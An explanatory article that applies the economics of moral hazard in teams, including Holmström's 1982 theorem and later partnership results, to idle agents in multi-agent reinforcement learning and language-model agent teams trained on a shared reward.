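# Free riding and moral hazard among AI agents trained on a shared reward

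## Teams of learning agents and the reward they share

A team member free rides by withholding effort that is worth more to the team than it costs, because the member bears the cost and gets only part of the benefit. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that people who divide a team's output among themselves tend to work too little for this reason. Researchers who train several artificial intelligence (AI) agents together report something that looks similar. The agents often learn from a shared reward, a single number that scores the team's result and goes in full to every agent. After training, one of them sometimes contributes almost nothing. Machine-learning researchers call it a "lazy agent", but "idle agent" is more neutral because it doesn't imply a cause.

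Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, designed a pair of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems together. A planning agent breaks the problem down and gives instructions, a reasoning agent carries them out, and the two take turns until the reasoning agent states an answer. Training rewards them only for that final answer. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes what a trained pair did when asked how many ways the letters of the word ELLIPSE can be arranged. The planning agent went straight to the calculation. It noted that L occurs twice but overlooked the second E, and arrived at 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank. The planning agent then declared the work finished, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct figure is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. If the reasoning agent had checked the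 letters itself, it might have caught the mistake.

The economists' explanation of shirking fits this case badly, although the behaviour looks similar. Holmström's workers each receive a share of the output, whereas each of these agents received the whole score. The reward did not penalise the reasoning agent for writing more. Both agents were also the same model, with one set of weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) run under two different prompts, so it is hard to say whose interest the blank message could have served. Zhang and colleagues trace the idleness to a term in the training formula that favours exchanges with fewer turns.

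Idle AI agents may be free riders in the economists' sense, or they may only resemble them. The distinction has some practical importance because developers now train much larger teams. Zhang notes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot has reported training its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 sub-agents.

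### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical score. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard set-up as a loop in which an agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action, and receives a new observation in response. A reward function scores the action. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. An action may be a force applied to a robot's joint or, for a language model, a single token (a word or a fragment of one), a whole message or a call to a search engine. A language model's policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text so far.

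Saying that a learning agent "maximises" reward describes the direction in which training changes its policy. The agent need not want anything. Words such as "lazy" and "shirking" are therefore metaphors until someone shows what in the reward or the training produces the behaviour.

Many systems learn by the policy gradient method. The agent tries out actions, and training then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high rewards become more probable. What counts as high depends on the situation. If attempts at a task usually earn between 90 and 100 points, an attempt that earns 91 is a poor one, even though 91 is a positive number. Training therefore compares each outcome with a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward to expect in that situation. The difference is the advantage, A. For an action a taken in situation s, the weights θ move in proportion to

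A × ∇θ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and ∇θ log π(a | s) is the direction in weight space that raises this probability. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. As Kapoor shows in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged while making single updates less erratic.

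Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of attempts at the same prompt. It calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the rest of the group's, so it doesn't need a second network to predict the reward.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the ELLIPSE problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The group's average reward is 0.25, so before any rescaling, a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. *ReMA*'s training method then gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, whichever agent took it. If the planning agent happens to solve the problem alone, the reasoning agent's blank turn gets as much credit as the planning agent's calculation.

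### Several learners and one reward

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines its subject as learning in which all agents share a single, joint reward. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own observations. The environment then returns a separate observation to each agent and one reward to the team. Each agent's rule for choosing actions is its local policy, and the set of all local policies is the joint policy. Each agent observes only part of the environment. For example, a warehouse robot gets only its own camera's view, and a sub-agent searching one archive has no information about what the others have found unless they report it.

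Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that when one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, their shared reward cannot show which action brought about the result. Working out how much each agent's actions contributed is called the credit assignment problem. Long exchanges make this problem worse. Zhang argues in a survey that if training spreads one final reward evenly over a growing number of decisions, the part that reflects any single decision becomes hard to tell from noise.

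How much the agents can learn from one another's experience depends on the training setup. Independent learners each run an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treat their teammates as part of the environment. This approach is simple and works without a central simulator. But the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing, and an agent's reward may rise or fall because of a teammate's action that it did not observe.

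A fully centralised learner avoids this by taking in all the observations and choosing all the actions at once, as a single agent would. But the number of joint actions grows quickly as agents are added. Two agents with ten possible actions each have 100 joint actions, and five have 100,000. Most researchers take a middle course, which Amato calls centralised training for decentralised execution, in which the learning algorithm may use information from every agent during training, but each agent later acts on its own observations alone. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the term "lazy agent", reports that agents can be idle even under a fully centralised learner.

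Such learning may settle at what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected payoff by changing only its own policy. If the agents receive only the shared reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change that raised one agent's payoff would raise the whole team's.

Agents that share a reward can reach an equilibrium that is not the best outcome for the team. Suppose two robots are trained to lift a heavy table. If both lift, the team earns 10. If neither lifts, it earns 0. If only one lifts, the table tips over and the team loses 5. Lifting together is an equilibrium, but so is standing still, because a robot that starts lifting alone lowers the team's reward from 0 to -5. Two learners that each adjust to the other's current behavior can settle into either equilibrium.

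### What effort costs an AI agent

An AI agent's effort is anything it does towards the team's result that uses something up, as work uses up an employee's time, attention and energy. In robotics, effort is movement or force. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two robots pushing an object towards a target, where each receives a penalty that grows with the square of its own force.

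For language-model agents, effort consists mostly of text, tool calls and time. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) considers verifying a claim, inspecting a plan and flagging a risk. Each uses tokens and computing power and delays the agent's other work, but the benefit often goes to another agent or the whole system.

Using up resources is not yet the same as bearing a private cost, which is a penalty or a lost gain that falls on the acting agent alone. Computing power costs somebody money, but if the bill never enters the reward, training has no reason to economise on it. A designer might instead subtract the whole team's token bill from the shared reward. Each agent then bears the cost of every other agent's tokens as well as its own, and the charge is real without being private. A private cost arises when the designer charges each agent for its own consumption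 only. Qu and colleagues write the payoff of agent i in that case as

uᵢ = R(a₁, …, aₙ) − cᵢ(aᵢ),

where R is the shared reward, which depends on the actions of all n agents, and cᵢ is a cost that depends on agent i's action alone.

An agent that helps its partner may also give up a chance to earn reward for itself. In a text game that Malenfant built for language models, an agent can look up a hidden hazard that threatens its partner's decision. The query lowers the agent's reward by 0.10, and the agent also gives up the chance of a local reward of 0.35, so it can lose 0.45 in all by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), by contrast, tests agents that neither lose nor gain anything themselves by helping. One agent asks another for information that it needs to complete a task, and the agents have instructions to maximise the group's revenue. An agent that withholds information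 in this setup saves nothing by doing so, so free riding in the economists' sense does not explain its behaviour.

Private costs also change the kind of game the agents are in. Du and colleagues call a setting "cooperative" only when all agents have the same reward function, and "mixed-motive" when the agents' individual rewards partly agree and partly conflict. By that definition, a team with a shared reward and private costs is mixed-motive. Qu and colleagues nevertheless call it collaborative, reasoning that all the agents seek the same reward and differ only in their private costs of effort. This difference in terminology can mislead readers who assume that agents in a "collaborative" system have nothing to gain at one another's expense.

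When agents have private costs, the team's reward alone no longer measures how well the team does. The team surplus is the team's output, counted once however many agents receive a reward for it, minus the agents' total private costs. The efforts that maximise this surplus are called the first best. Moral hazard is the incentive problem that arises when nobody can observe or reward an agent's effort directly, so payment has to depend on something else, such as the team's result.

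Authors use "free riding" in different ways. Qu and colleagues measure it in two-agent games as the difference between the two partners' costs. Researchers can compute this difference without knowing the first best, but it also counts some harmless arrangements as free riding. For example, if a task needs only one button press, the partner that doesn't press the button counts as a free rider, even though a second press would add nothing.

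### Four reasons for an idle agent

An agent may be idle for any of four reasons. Idleness may be efficient, because the agent's effort would use up more value than it would add to the team's output. Effort may raise the team surplus but lower the agent's own payoff, even when its teammates do their part. The team may be stuck in a bad equilibrium, in which effort would be worthwhile if the teammates also changed their policies, but no agent gains by changing alone. Or the learning signal may be too noisy or biased for training to find effort that would raise even the agent's own payoff.

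The same behaviour can have several causes. Suppose one agent writes code and another, assigned to review it, approves everything unread. Perhaps the code so rarely contains errors that catching them would not justify the effort of reading it. Perhaps the reviewer alone is penalised for the tokens it uses to read, and the penalty exceeds its gain from better code. Perhaps the writer has learned to ignore comments because they were always empty, and the reviewer has learned to leave them empty because the writer ignores them. Or perhaps careful reviews would raise the reward, but the tasks vary so much in difficulty that the effect is hard to detect.

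Measuring how little an agent contributes does not show which of these causes is at work. Zhang and colleagues block the model's access to one agent's message and record how far the probabilities of the next output shift. A small shift means the message hardly mattered. This is a reasonable test for idleness, but a reviewer with nothing useful to add would score as low as one that saves tokens to the team's detriment. To separate the causes, one has to make the idle agent work and measure how the team surplus and the agent's own payoff change, first with its teammates' policies fixed and then with those policies free to change.

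The four causes call for different remedies. Efficient idleness needs no remedy, except perhaps a smaller team, and forcing the agent to work would lower the surplus. If private incentives are the cause, the designer has to change the agent's rewards or penalties, or find a way to observe its effort. If the agents are in a bad equilibrium, they have to change together, and the designer could, for instance, train them with other partners or from another starting point. A larger reward for the reviewer achieves little while the writer still ignores its comments. A poor learning signal needs better credit assignment or a corrected training formula. Multiplying the same noisy reward by ten would not help, because the noise would grow by the same factor.

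## Holmström's theorem: why dividing a team's output weakens effort

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, traced free riding to the way a team pays its members. If they divide their output among themselves and nobody can observe individual effort, no formula for dividing it gives all of them a reason to work as hard as would be best for the team. Holmström was writing about firms and partnerships, but the proof assumes nothing about the agents except that each chooses the effort with the highest payoff for itself.

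### The model

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, restates the model and fills gaps in the original proof. A team has n ≥ 2 agents. Each agent i chooses an effort aᵢ that nobody else can observe. The efforts together produce an output x(a₁, …, aₙ), a sum of money that everyone can observe. More effort always produces more output, with constant or diminishing returns. Effort costs agent i vᵢ(aᵢ), which rises at a constant or increasing rate.

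Before they start work, the agents agree on a sharing rule, which fixes a payment sᵢ(x) to each agent for every output that might result. The payments can depend only on x, because x is all that anyone can check. They must also satisfy budget balance, meaning that they add up to exactly the output:

s₁(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x for every x.

A share may be negative, so some agents may pay fines that go to other agents. Agent i's payoff is sᵢ(x) − vᵢ(aᵢ).

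The agents in this model are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average payoff. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) treats risk-averse agents. Because the agents here value money equally, moving it between them leaves the team surplus unchanged, and the first best depends only on their efforts. Holmström's theorem is that when the first best requires some effort from every agent, no sharing rule makes it a Nash equilibrium. Under any rule, at least one agent gains by departing from its first-best effort when the others keep to theirs.

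### An equal split

Suppose two agents produce x = a₁ + a₂, where aᵢ is agent i's effort, and effort costs each agent aᵢ²/2. A small increase in an agent's effort adds 1 to output per unit of effort and costs aᵢ per unit, so the team gains from more effort until each agent's effort reaches 1. Output is then 2, each agent bears a cost of 1/2, and the surplus is 1.

If the agents split the output equally, agent 1 receives

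(a₁ + a₂)/2 − a₁²/2.

An extra unit of effort now earns the agent only 1/2, so it stops at an effort of 1/2, and agent 2 does the same. Output falls to 1, each agent's cost falls to 1/8, and the surplus is 0.75. Each agent gets 0.375 instead of the 0.5 it would get at the first best. Neither agent can raise its own payoff by changing only its own effort. An agent that raised its effort to 1 while its partner stayed at 1/2 would receive 0.75, incur a cost of 0.5 and be left with only 0.25.

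Unequal shares lower the surplus in this example. With shares of 80% and 20%, the agents choose efforts of 0.8 and 0.2, and the surplus is 0.66. If one agent receives the whole output, it works at the first-best level, but the other does nothing and the surplus is 0.5.

The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. Under equal shares, each of n agents makes an effort of 1/n, so total output stays at 1 however many agents join. The surplus is 1 − 1/(2n), compared with n/2 at the first best.

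| Agents | Effort of each under equal shares | Surplus under equal shares | First-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 |

### Why no sharing rule works

Perhaps a cleverer rule than fixed percentages would do better. A short argument from calculus rules out many candidates. At the first best, a small increase in any agent's effort adds exactly as much to output as it costs:

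∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

An agent that considers only its own payoff compares the cost with its own extra pay:

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Here sᵢ′(x) is agent i's share of an extra unit of output. Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every agent, which means each agent would have to receive all of any extra output. As Rasmusen (2005) observes in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, this is impossible under budget balance, because the n agents' shares of an extra unit must add up to 1, not n.

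Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, shows that a risk-neutral agent who works alone and keeps all the output, less a fixed fee, chooses the first-best effort even when nobody can observe it. Hidden effort is therefore a problem here only when the output must also be divided.

Border calls the calculus argument a "fake proof" because it covers only differentiable rules, under which pay changes smoothly with output. The agents might instead agree on a large fine that applies as soon as output falls below the first-best level. Pay then jumps at that point, so sᵢ′(x) does not exist there and the equations above do not apply. The general proof, which also covers such rules, assumes that some sharing rule makes the first-best efforts aᵢ* an equilibrium, with output x*, and derives a contradiction.

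1. Take a small shortfall in output, ε. Each agent j could cause exactly this shortfall alone, by cutting its effort from aⱼ* to some lower level aⱼ(ε) while the others keep to the first best.
2. Pay depends only on output, so agent j's pay would drop from sⱼ(x*) to sⱼ(x* − ε). If the first best is an equilibrium, this drop must be at least as large as the cost the agent saves:

   sⱼ(x*) − sⱼ(x* − ε) ≥ vⱼ(aⱼ*) − vⱼ(aⱼ(ε)).

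3. Nobody can tell who caused the shortfall, so the same drop in output has to deter every agent, and the inequality must hold for all n of them at once. Add the n inequalities together. By budget balance, total pay falls by exactly ε, so ε must be at least as large as the sum of the n savings.
4. At the first best, an extra unit of output costs any agent exactly one unit of effort cost. Each agent's saving is therefore close to ε, and the savings add up to about nε. As ε shrinks, the error in this approximation becomes negligible compared with ε. The inequality then requires 1 ≥ n, but the team has at least two agents.

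In the two-agent example, an agent that cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095 and causes an output shortfall of 0.1. To deter both agents, the rule would have to lower each one's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 combined, but output has fallen by only 0.1. A heavy fine on agent 1 does not help, because the money goes to agent 2, who would then profit from causing the shortfall.

### When effort comes in large steps

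The last step of the proof assumes that agents can vary their effort by small amounts and that output responds smoothly. Some teams escape the theorem because one of these assumptions fails. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, found the exact condition for a team to sustain the first best, which Miller (1997) restates in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*. For an output y that every agent could bring about by changing its effort alone, let aᵢ(y) be the effort with which agent i would do so. A sharing rule that sustains the first best exists if and only if, for every such y,

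y − [v₁(a₁(y)) + … + vₙ(aₙ(y))] ≤ the first-best surplus.

For shortfalls, this is the inequality from step 3 in another form. In the two-agent example, an output of 1.5 means that whichever agent slacked exerted an effort of 0.5. The left-hand side is 1.5 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 1.25, which exceeds the first-best surplus of 1.

Now suppose the same two agents can choose only between efforts of 0 and 1. Under an equal split, an agent that stops working loses 1/2 in pay and saves 1/2 in cost, so it gains nothing. The first best is therefore an equilibrium, although each agent is indifferent between working and stopping. AI agents make many all-or-nothing choices like this, such as whether to run a set of tests before handing over code.

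Large steps are not always enough. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, considers two partners who each either work, at a cost of 1, or shirk. One worker alone produces 1, and two together produce a larger amount, π. It is efficient for both to work if π is at least 2, but a sharing rule can sustain this only if π is at least 3. Each partner saves 1 by shirking, so to deter both, their shares must fall by at least 2 in total when one shirks. If π is below 3, output falls by less than that. The problem arises because output is the same whichever partner shirks. If one partner's shirking reduced output by 1 and the other's by 1.5, the partners could tell from the output who had shirked, and the rule could fine that partner and pay the other. Legros and Matthews conclude that teams with a finite number of effort levels can typically sustain the first best.

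They reach the same conclusion for teams whose inputs are needed in fixed proportions. Suppose output is twice the *smaller* of the two efforts, with costs as before. The first best is again an effort of 1 each, with a surplus of 1. Under an equal split, an agent that cuts its effort slightly below 1 reduces output by twice the cut, so its pay falls by the amount of the cut. It saves slightly less than that in effort costs, so it has no reason to do so. But the agents may get stuck at a lower level. If both make an effort of 0.3, neither gains by working harder alone, because the extra effort would add nothing to output.

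### What happens when a premise fails

Holmström's conclusion rests on five premises besides smoothness:

- effort has a private cost;
- pay can depend only on total output;
- the efforts determine output without any element of chance;
- the agents play once, and each chooses its best effort given the others' efforts;
- the agents' shares add up to the output.

Later work on partnerships has examined what happens without them.

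#### Private cost

Holmström's theorem applies only when at least two agents have a private cost of effort. If none do, they gain nothing by withholding effort, so any rule that gives each agent a positive percentage of the output makes all of them work as hard as they can. If only one does, the team can give that agent the whole output less a fixed sum and divide the fixed sum among the others, who have no reason to slack.

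A small cost may also be harmless, but only if effort has an upper limit. Suppose effort in the additive example costs c × aᵢ²/2. Without a limit, a lower c raises both the first-best effort and the effort under equal shares, and two agents still lose a quarter of the possible surplus. But if effort cannot exceed 1, they lose nothing when c is 1/2 or less, because each agent's half of the extra output then covers the cost of every unit of effort up to the limit. For n agents, c has to be 1/n or less, so a cost that is harmless for two agents may cause free riding in a larger team.

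#### Observing more than total output

If everyone could observe each agent's effort, the sharing rule could fine whoever fell short and give the money to the rest. Miller shows that in a team of three or more, it is enough for one partner to see what one other partner does and report on it.

If output falls short and the observer reports that the watched partner did its part, that partner receives most of the output and the unwatched partners receive nothing. If the observer gives a bad report, the watched partner receives nothing and the unwatched ones benefit. The observer gets a small percentage either way, but after a bad report Miller's rule calculates it from the first-best output instead of the lower actual output. The observer therefore gains by reporting a shortfall it has seen. It would also report one it had caused itself, but it would then lose the rest of its normal share, so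 it has no reason to slack. The payments always add up to the output, and no partner has to pay a fine.

This scheme fails with only two partners, because any money taken from the watched partner has to go to the observer, who could slack and then blame the other. Miller proves that a pair can sustain the first best only if it could have done so without observation.

#### Output that depends on chance

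Randomness in a team's output can reduce free riding, even though a bad result then no longer proves that anybody slacked. Williams and Radner (1988), in *Efficiency in Partnership When The Joint Output is Uncertain*, first showed that partners whose output is partly random can sometimes reach the first best while sharing all of it. Legros and Matsushima (1991) later found the necessary and sufficient condition for this.

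The method works when each agent's slacking changes the probabilities of different outputs. Suppose a team usually produces 10 but sometimes produces 6 or 4. When both agents work, each of the lower outputs occurs 10% of the time. If agent 1 slacks, only the chance of 6 rises, to 30%. If agent 2 slacks, only the chance of 4 rises, also to 30%. The agents split the output equally, except that agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount T when output is 6, and agent 2 pays agent 1 T when output is 4. These transfers cancel out on average when both agents work. An agent that slacks pays an extra 0.2 × T on average, so a large enough T deters both from slacking.

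Randomness in output does not help if slacking by any agent changes the odds of each output in the same way. Suppose a random disturbance raises or lowers the sum a₁ + a₂ in the additive example. The odds of each output still depend only on that sum, so a low output gives no evidence of who slacked. If the disturbance has a smooth distribution, average pay is a smooth function of effort even under a rule with sudden fines, so the short calculus argument applies to every sharing rule. The same problem arises when a team can only succeed or fail. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, show that conditions sufficient for the first best hold in most models with random output, but that the exceptions include many important cases.

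#### Random effort

The theorem excludes an equilibrium in which every agent makes its first-best effort with certainty. Legros and Matthews found that many teams can still come close to the first best if one partner occasionally chooses the wrong effort on purpose. In a version of this result for the additive example, Agent 2 always makes an effort of 1, while Agent 1 makes an effort of 1 98% of the time and does nothing the other 2%. Output is 2 when both work and 1 when only Agent 2 does, and the surplus averages 0.99, compared with 0.75 under an equal split.

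The following sharing rule makes this behaviour an equilibrium. If output x is at least 1, agent 1 receives 1/2 + (x − 1)²/2 and agent 2 receives the rest, so they split an output of 1 or 2 equally. If output is below 1, agent 1 receives all of it, and agent 2 also pays agent 1 a fine of 13.

Agent 1's pay rises exactly as fast as its cost of effort, so it ends up with 1/2 whatever it does and has no reason to depart from the plan. Agent 2's pay hardly changes when output falls slightly below 2, so it is tempted to cut its effort. But if agent 2 slacks when agent 1 happens to be idle, output falls below 1, which proves that agent 2 slacked. The 2% risk of this outcome costs agent 2 more on average than it could gain by slacking.

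The fine has to grow as the team approaches the first best, because agent 1's idleness exposes agent 2 less often. A surplus of 0.999 would require a fine of about 125, more than sixty times the first-best output. Legros, who analysed the same example with both partners choosing at random, also needed fines that grow without limit. The partners never pay such fines in equilibrium, but the threat works only if they could pay them. Legros and Matthews therefore regard the partners' ability to pay as the only limit on how close a team can come to the first best.

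AI agents might have trouble learning this arrangement. A learning agent in agent 1's place would receive the same payoff whatever effort it chose, so its reward would give it no reason to keep to the 98% and 2% frequencies. If it drifted towards working all the time, agent 2 would face little risk of exposure and would start to slack.

#### Repeated play

Agents that work together repeatedly can punish a shortfall by working less in future. In the additive example with equal shares, suppose both agents make an effort of 1 until output falls below 2, and then switch permanently to efforts of 1/2. Each agent earns 0.5 per round while both cooperate and 0.375 per round afterwards. An agent that slacks can earn at most 0.625 in that round, so it gains 0.125 once and loses 0.125 in every later round. The first best is therefore an equilibrium if each agent values a payoff in the next round at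 least half as much as the same payoff now. This strategy requires memory of earlier rounds, so an AI agent that starts every task with no record of previous ones could not follow it.

The punishment works less well when output depends partly on chance, because bad luck can trigger it. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, study two partners whose project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and an effort of aᵢ costs partner i q × aᵢ². With q = 2.8, each partner earns about 0.27 in a single round, compared with about 0.36 at the first best. Repeating the game raises each partner's average payoff per round to at most 0.30, however patient the partners are, as long as they discount later payoffs at all.

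Partners reach 0.30 by each making an effort of 0.5, well above the first-best 0.36. These efforts make success certain, so a failure proves that somebody slacked, and both partners respond by reverting to their one-round efforts. At the first-best efforts, the project would fail more than a quarter of the time through bad luck alone, and the partners would keep punishing each other for it. Radner and colleagues show that the partners can attain the first best if they don't discount the future at all. According to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, the negative result depends on the project having only two possible outcomes. With more varied outcomes, patient partners can often come close to the first best, because the outcomes carry some information about who slacked.

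#### Dividing the output

The theorem no longer holds if the payments need not add up to the output, and Holmström's remedy was a principal who runs such a scheme. The partners could also agree to destroy part of any output that falls short of a target. Economists often rule this out because, as Rasmusen explains, if the partners aimed for 100 and produced 99, they would all prefer to tear up the agreement and share the 99, and each of them could foresee this when choosing how hard to work. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that it is enough for the payments to match the output on average, but somebody outside the team must then cover any difference.

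The simplest alternative to dividing the output is to pay all of it to every agent. In the additive example, each agent's payoff becomes a₁ + a₂ − aᵢ²/2. Each agent now receives the full 1 that an extra unit of its effort adds to output, so both choose the first-best effort of 1. The payments to the two agents total 4, but the team produces only 2.

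## Whether the theorem applies when every agent receives the whole reward

No firm could afford to pay its whole output to every employee. If 100 agents in the additive example each made the first-best effort of 1, they would produce 100 in total but be paid 10,000, and someone outside the team would have to supply the other 9,900. A trainer of AI agents doesn't have this problem, because the reward is a number that the training program can copy into every agent's update.

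Holmström's theorem doesn't cover the usual way of training on a shared reward, because budget balance requires payments that add up to x, and copying the reward to all n agents makes them add up to n × x. Border considers a looser condition that lets a team throw away part of its output, but it still caps total payments at x. With a copied reward, every agent in the additive example makes the first-best effort, however large the team is.

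### Teams without a conflict of interest

Economists had studied groups of this kind before Holmström. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who developed the theory of teams from the 1950s onwards, used "team" to mean people who have different information and make separate decisions but pursue a common goal. Their theory deals with what each member should observe, what to tell the others and how to act on what they know. Amato's definition of cooperative multi-agent learning has much the same structure.

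Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, noted that such a team has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest. Employees often do have one, so Groves asked how the head of an organisation could pay them to behave as if they formed a team. One way is to pay a wage to everyone who follows the best strategy and nothing to anyone else. But the head would then have to know what each employee did and what each should have done. Profit-sharing requires less information. Employee i receives

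αᵢ × ω + Aᵢ,

where ω is the organisation's payoff, αᵢ is any positive number and Aᵢ is a fixed salary. An employee can then raise its pay only by raising ω, so the best joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium. In a footnote, Groves remarks that the payments can be "success indicators" instead of money, in which case they need not add up to any particular part of the payoff. A copied training reward fits this description, with αᵢ = 1 and Aᵢ = 0.

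Profit-sharing works here even if the fractions αᵢ add up to exactly 1. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, because the employees in Groves's scheme care only about their pay and have no private cost of effort. Groves acknowledges that one might expect a larger fraction to motivate people more, but doesn't analyze this.

Groves also considers a company whose units each keep their own profit. A manager who cares only about one unit may send head office false information to get a better decision for that unit. Groves proposes paying each manager the unit's own profit plus the profit that head office expects all the other units to make, minus a fixed charge. Each manager's total then rises and falls with the expected profit of the whole company, so a manager earns more by reporting honestly and making good decisions. Like a copied reward, the scheme credits the same gain to several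 people.

### Dividing a reward that stands alone

If the agents' objectives contain no other term, dividing the shared reward by n does not change the best policies or the equilibria, because every comparison between policies comes out the same. Suppose one policy earns a team of four a reward of 8 and another earns it 6. After division, each agent receives 2 under the first policy and 1.5 under the second, so the first is still better.

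The training updates also keep their direction. In policy gradient training, each advantage shrinks to 1/n of its former size, which shortens the steps, but the trainer can offset this by multiplying the step size by n. This correction is often unnecessary with GRPO, because the standard version divides the advantages in a group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier example with two correct attempts out of eight, the advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 become about 1.73 and −0.58. Halving all the rewards halves both the original advantages and the standard deviation, so the results stay the same.

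Dividing the shared reward does matter when the objective contains other terms. Qu and colleagues, for example, include a small bonus for varied behaviour in each agent's objective, and trainers of language models often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. If the trainer divides only the shared reward by four, these terms, and any penalty for the agent's own tokens, become four times as strong relative to it.

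### Agents that bear their own costs

When effort has a private cost, agent i's payoff is uᵢ = R − cᵢ, and the team surplus is

S = R(a₁, …, aₙ) − [c₁(a₁) + … + cₙ(aₙ)].

An agent that cares about uᵢ ignores its teammates' costs, so one might expect its choices to conflict with the surplus. They don't, as long as every agent receives all of R. Suppose agent i changes its action from aᵢ to bᵢ while the others keep theirs, which we can write together as a₋ᵢ. Its payoff changes by

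[R(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [cᵢ(bᵢ) − cᵢ(aᵢ)].

The change in the surplus equals the change in agent i's payoff minus the change in the teammates' costs. Those costs depend only on the teammates' own actions, which have stayed the same, so the surplus and agent i's payoff change by the same amount. For example, if rechecking a calculation raises the reward by 3 and costs agent i 2, both rise by 1. If the check costs 4, both fall by 1.

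When every agent receives the whole reward, the agents are playing a potential game. This means that when one player alone changes its action, a single function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Here the potential is the team surplus. When the surplus is at its maximum, no agent can gain by changing its action alone, because any gain would raise the surplus by the same amount. The first best is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

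*Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games* (Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli, 2021) proves a more general result. In its games, player i receives αᵢ times a common benefit and bears its own cost. The potential is the common benefit minus the sum of the players' costs, with each cost divided by that player's αᵢ. With a copied reward, every αᵢ is 1, so the potential is again the team surplus. The paper also shows that there is only one equilibrium if the common benefit rises with the players' total effort at a constant or diminishing rate and each player's cost rises at an increasing rate. The additive example meets these conditions, so its only equilibrium under a copied reward is the first best.

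A trainer could also subtract the whole team's costs from the shared reward and give the result, S, to every agent. This would not change any agent's incentives, because an agent cannot affect its teammates' costs. But it would make learning somewhat harder, because the teammates' varying costs would add noise to the agent's reward.

The argument fails if one agent's action affects another's penalties, as often happens when agents take turns. Suppose a planning agent saves 50 tokens by writing vague instructions, and the reasoning agent then uses 200 extra tokens to work out what they mean. If each agent is penalized only for its own tokens, the planner gains by being vague, although the team uses 150 more tokens. The planner free rides even though it receives the whole reward. The trainer should instead penalize both agents for the team's total. One of Qu and colleagues' training environments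 penalizes agents for collisions, so one agent can similarly cause another's penalty.

### Equilibria that are worse than the first best

The potential argument proves that the first best is an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (2025) states formally that the best solution for the team is always an equilibrium of a potential game, but that a further assumption is needed for every equilibrium to be the best solution for the team.

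The example in which output is twice the smaller of two efforts has many equilibria when both agents receive the whole output and effort again costs aᵢ²/2. Any effort from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium if both agents make it. As before, an agent gains nothing by working harder than its partner. If it worked less, it would lose 2 in reward for each unit of effort and save less than that in effort costs. The surplus is highest, at 1, when both efforts are 1, and it is 0 when both are 0 or both are 2. Giving each agent the whole reward therefore removes the incentive to work less than a partner who makes the first-best effort, but it doesn't ensure that both agents choose that effort. The two robots that had to lift a table could get stuck in the same way even with no private cost of effort.

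### Two robots and a distant target

In Qu and colleagues' example of two robots pushing an object, the target is at distance ā, and the object travels a₁ + a₂ if the robots push with forces a₁ and a₂. Both receive the shared reward

R = −(a₁ + a₂ − ā)²/2,

which falls as the object stops further from the target, and each bears a private cost of aᵢ²/2.

Suppose the target is ā = 15 units away. Robot 1 gains from pushing harder as long as the remaining distance, 15 − a₁ − a₂, exceeds its own force, a₁. The same is true of robot 2, so in equilibrium each pushes with a force of 5, or ā/3. The object travels 10 units and stops 5 units short of the target.

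The equilibrium is the first best, as the potential argument implies, so the shortfall does not come from free riding. When each robot pushes with a force of 5, the reward is −12.5 and each robot's cost is 12.5, so the surplus is −37.5. If each pushed with a force of 6, the reward would improve to −4.5, but each robot's cost would rise to 18 and the surplus would fall to −40.5.

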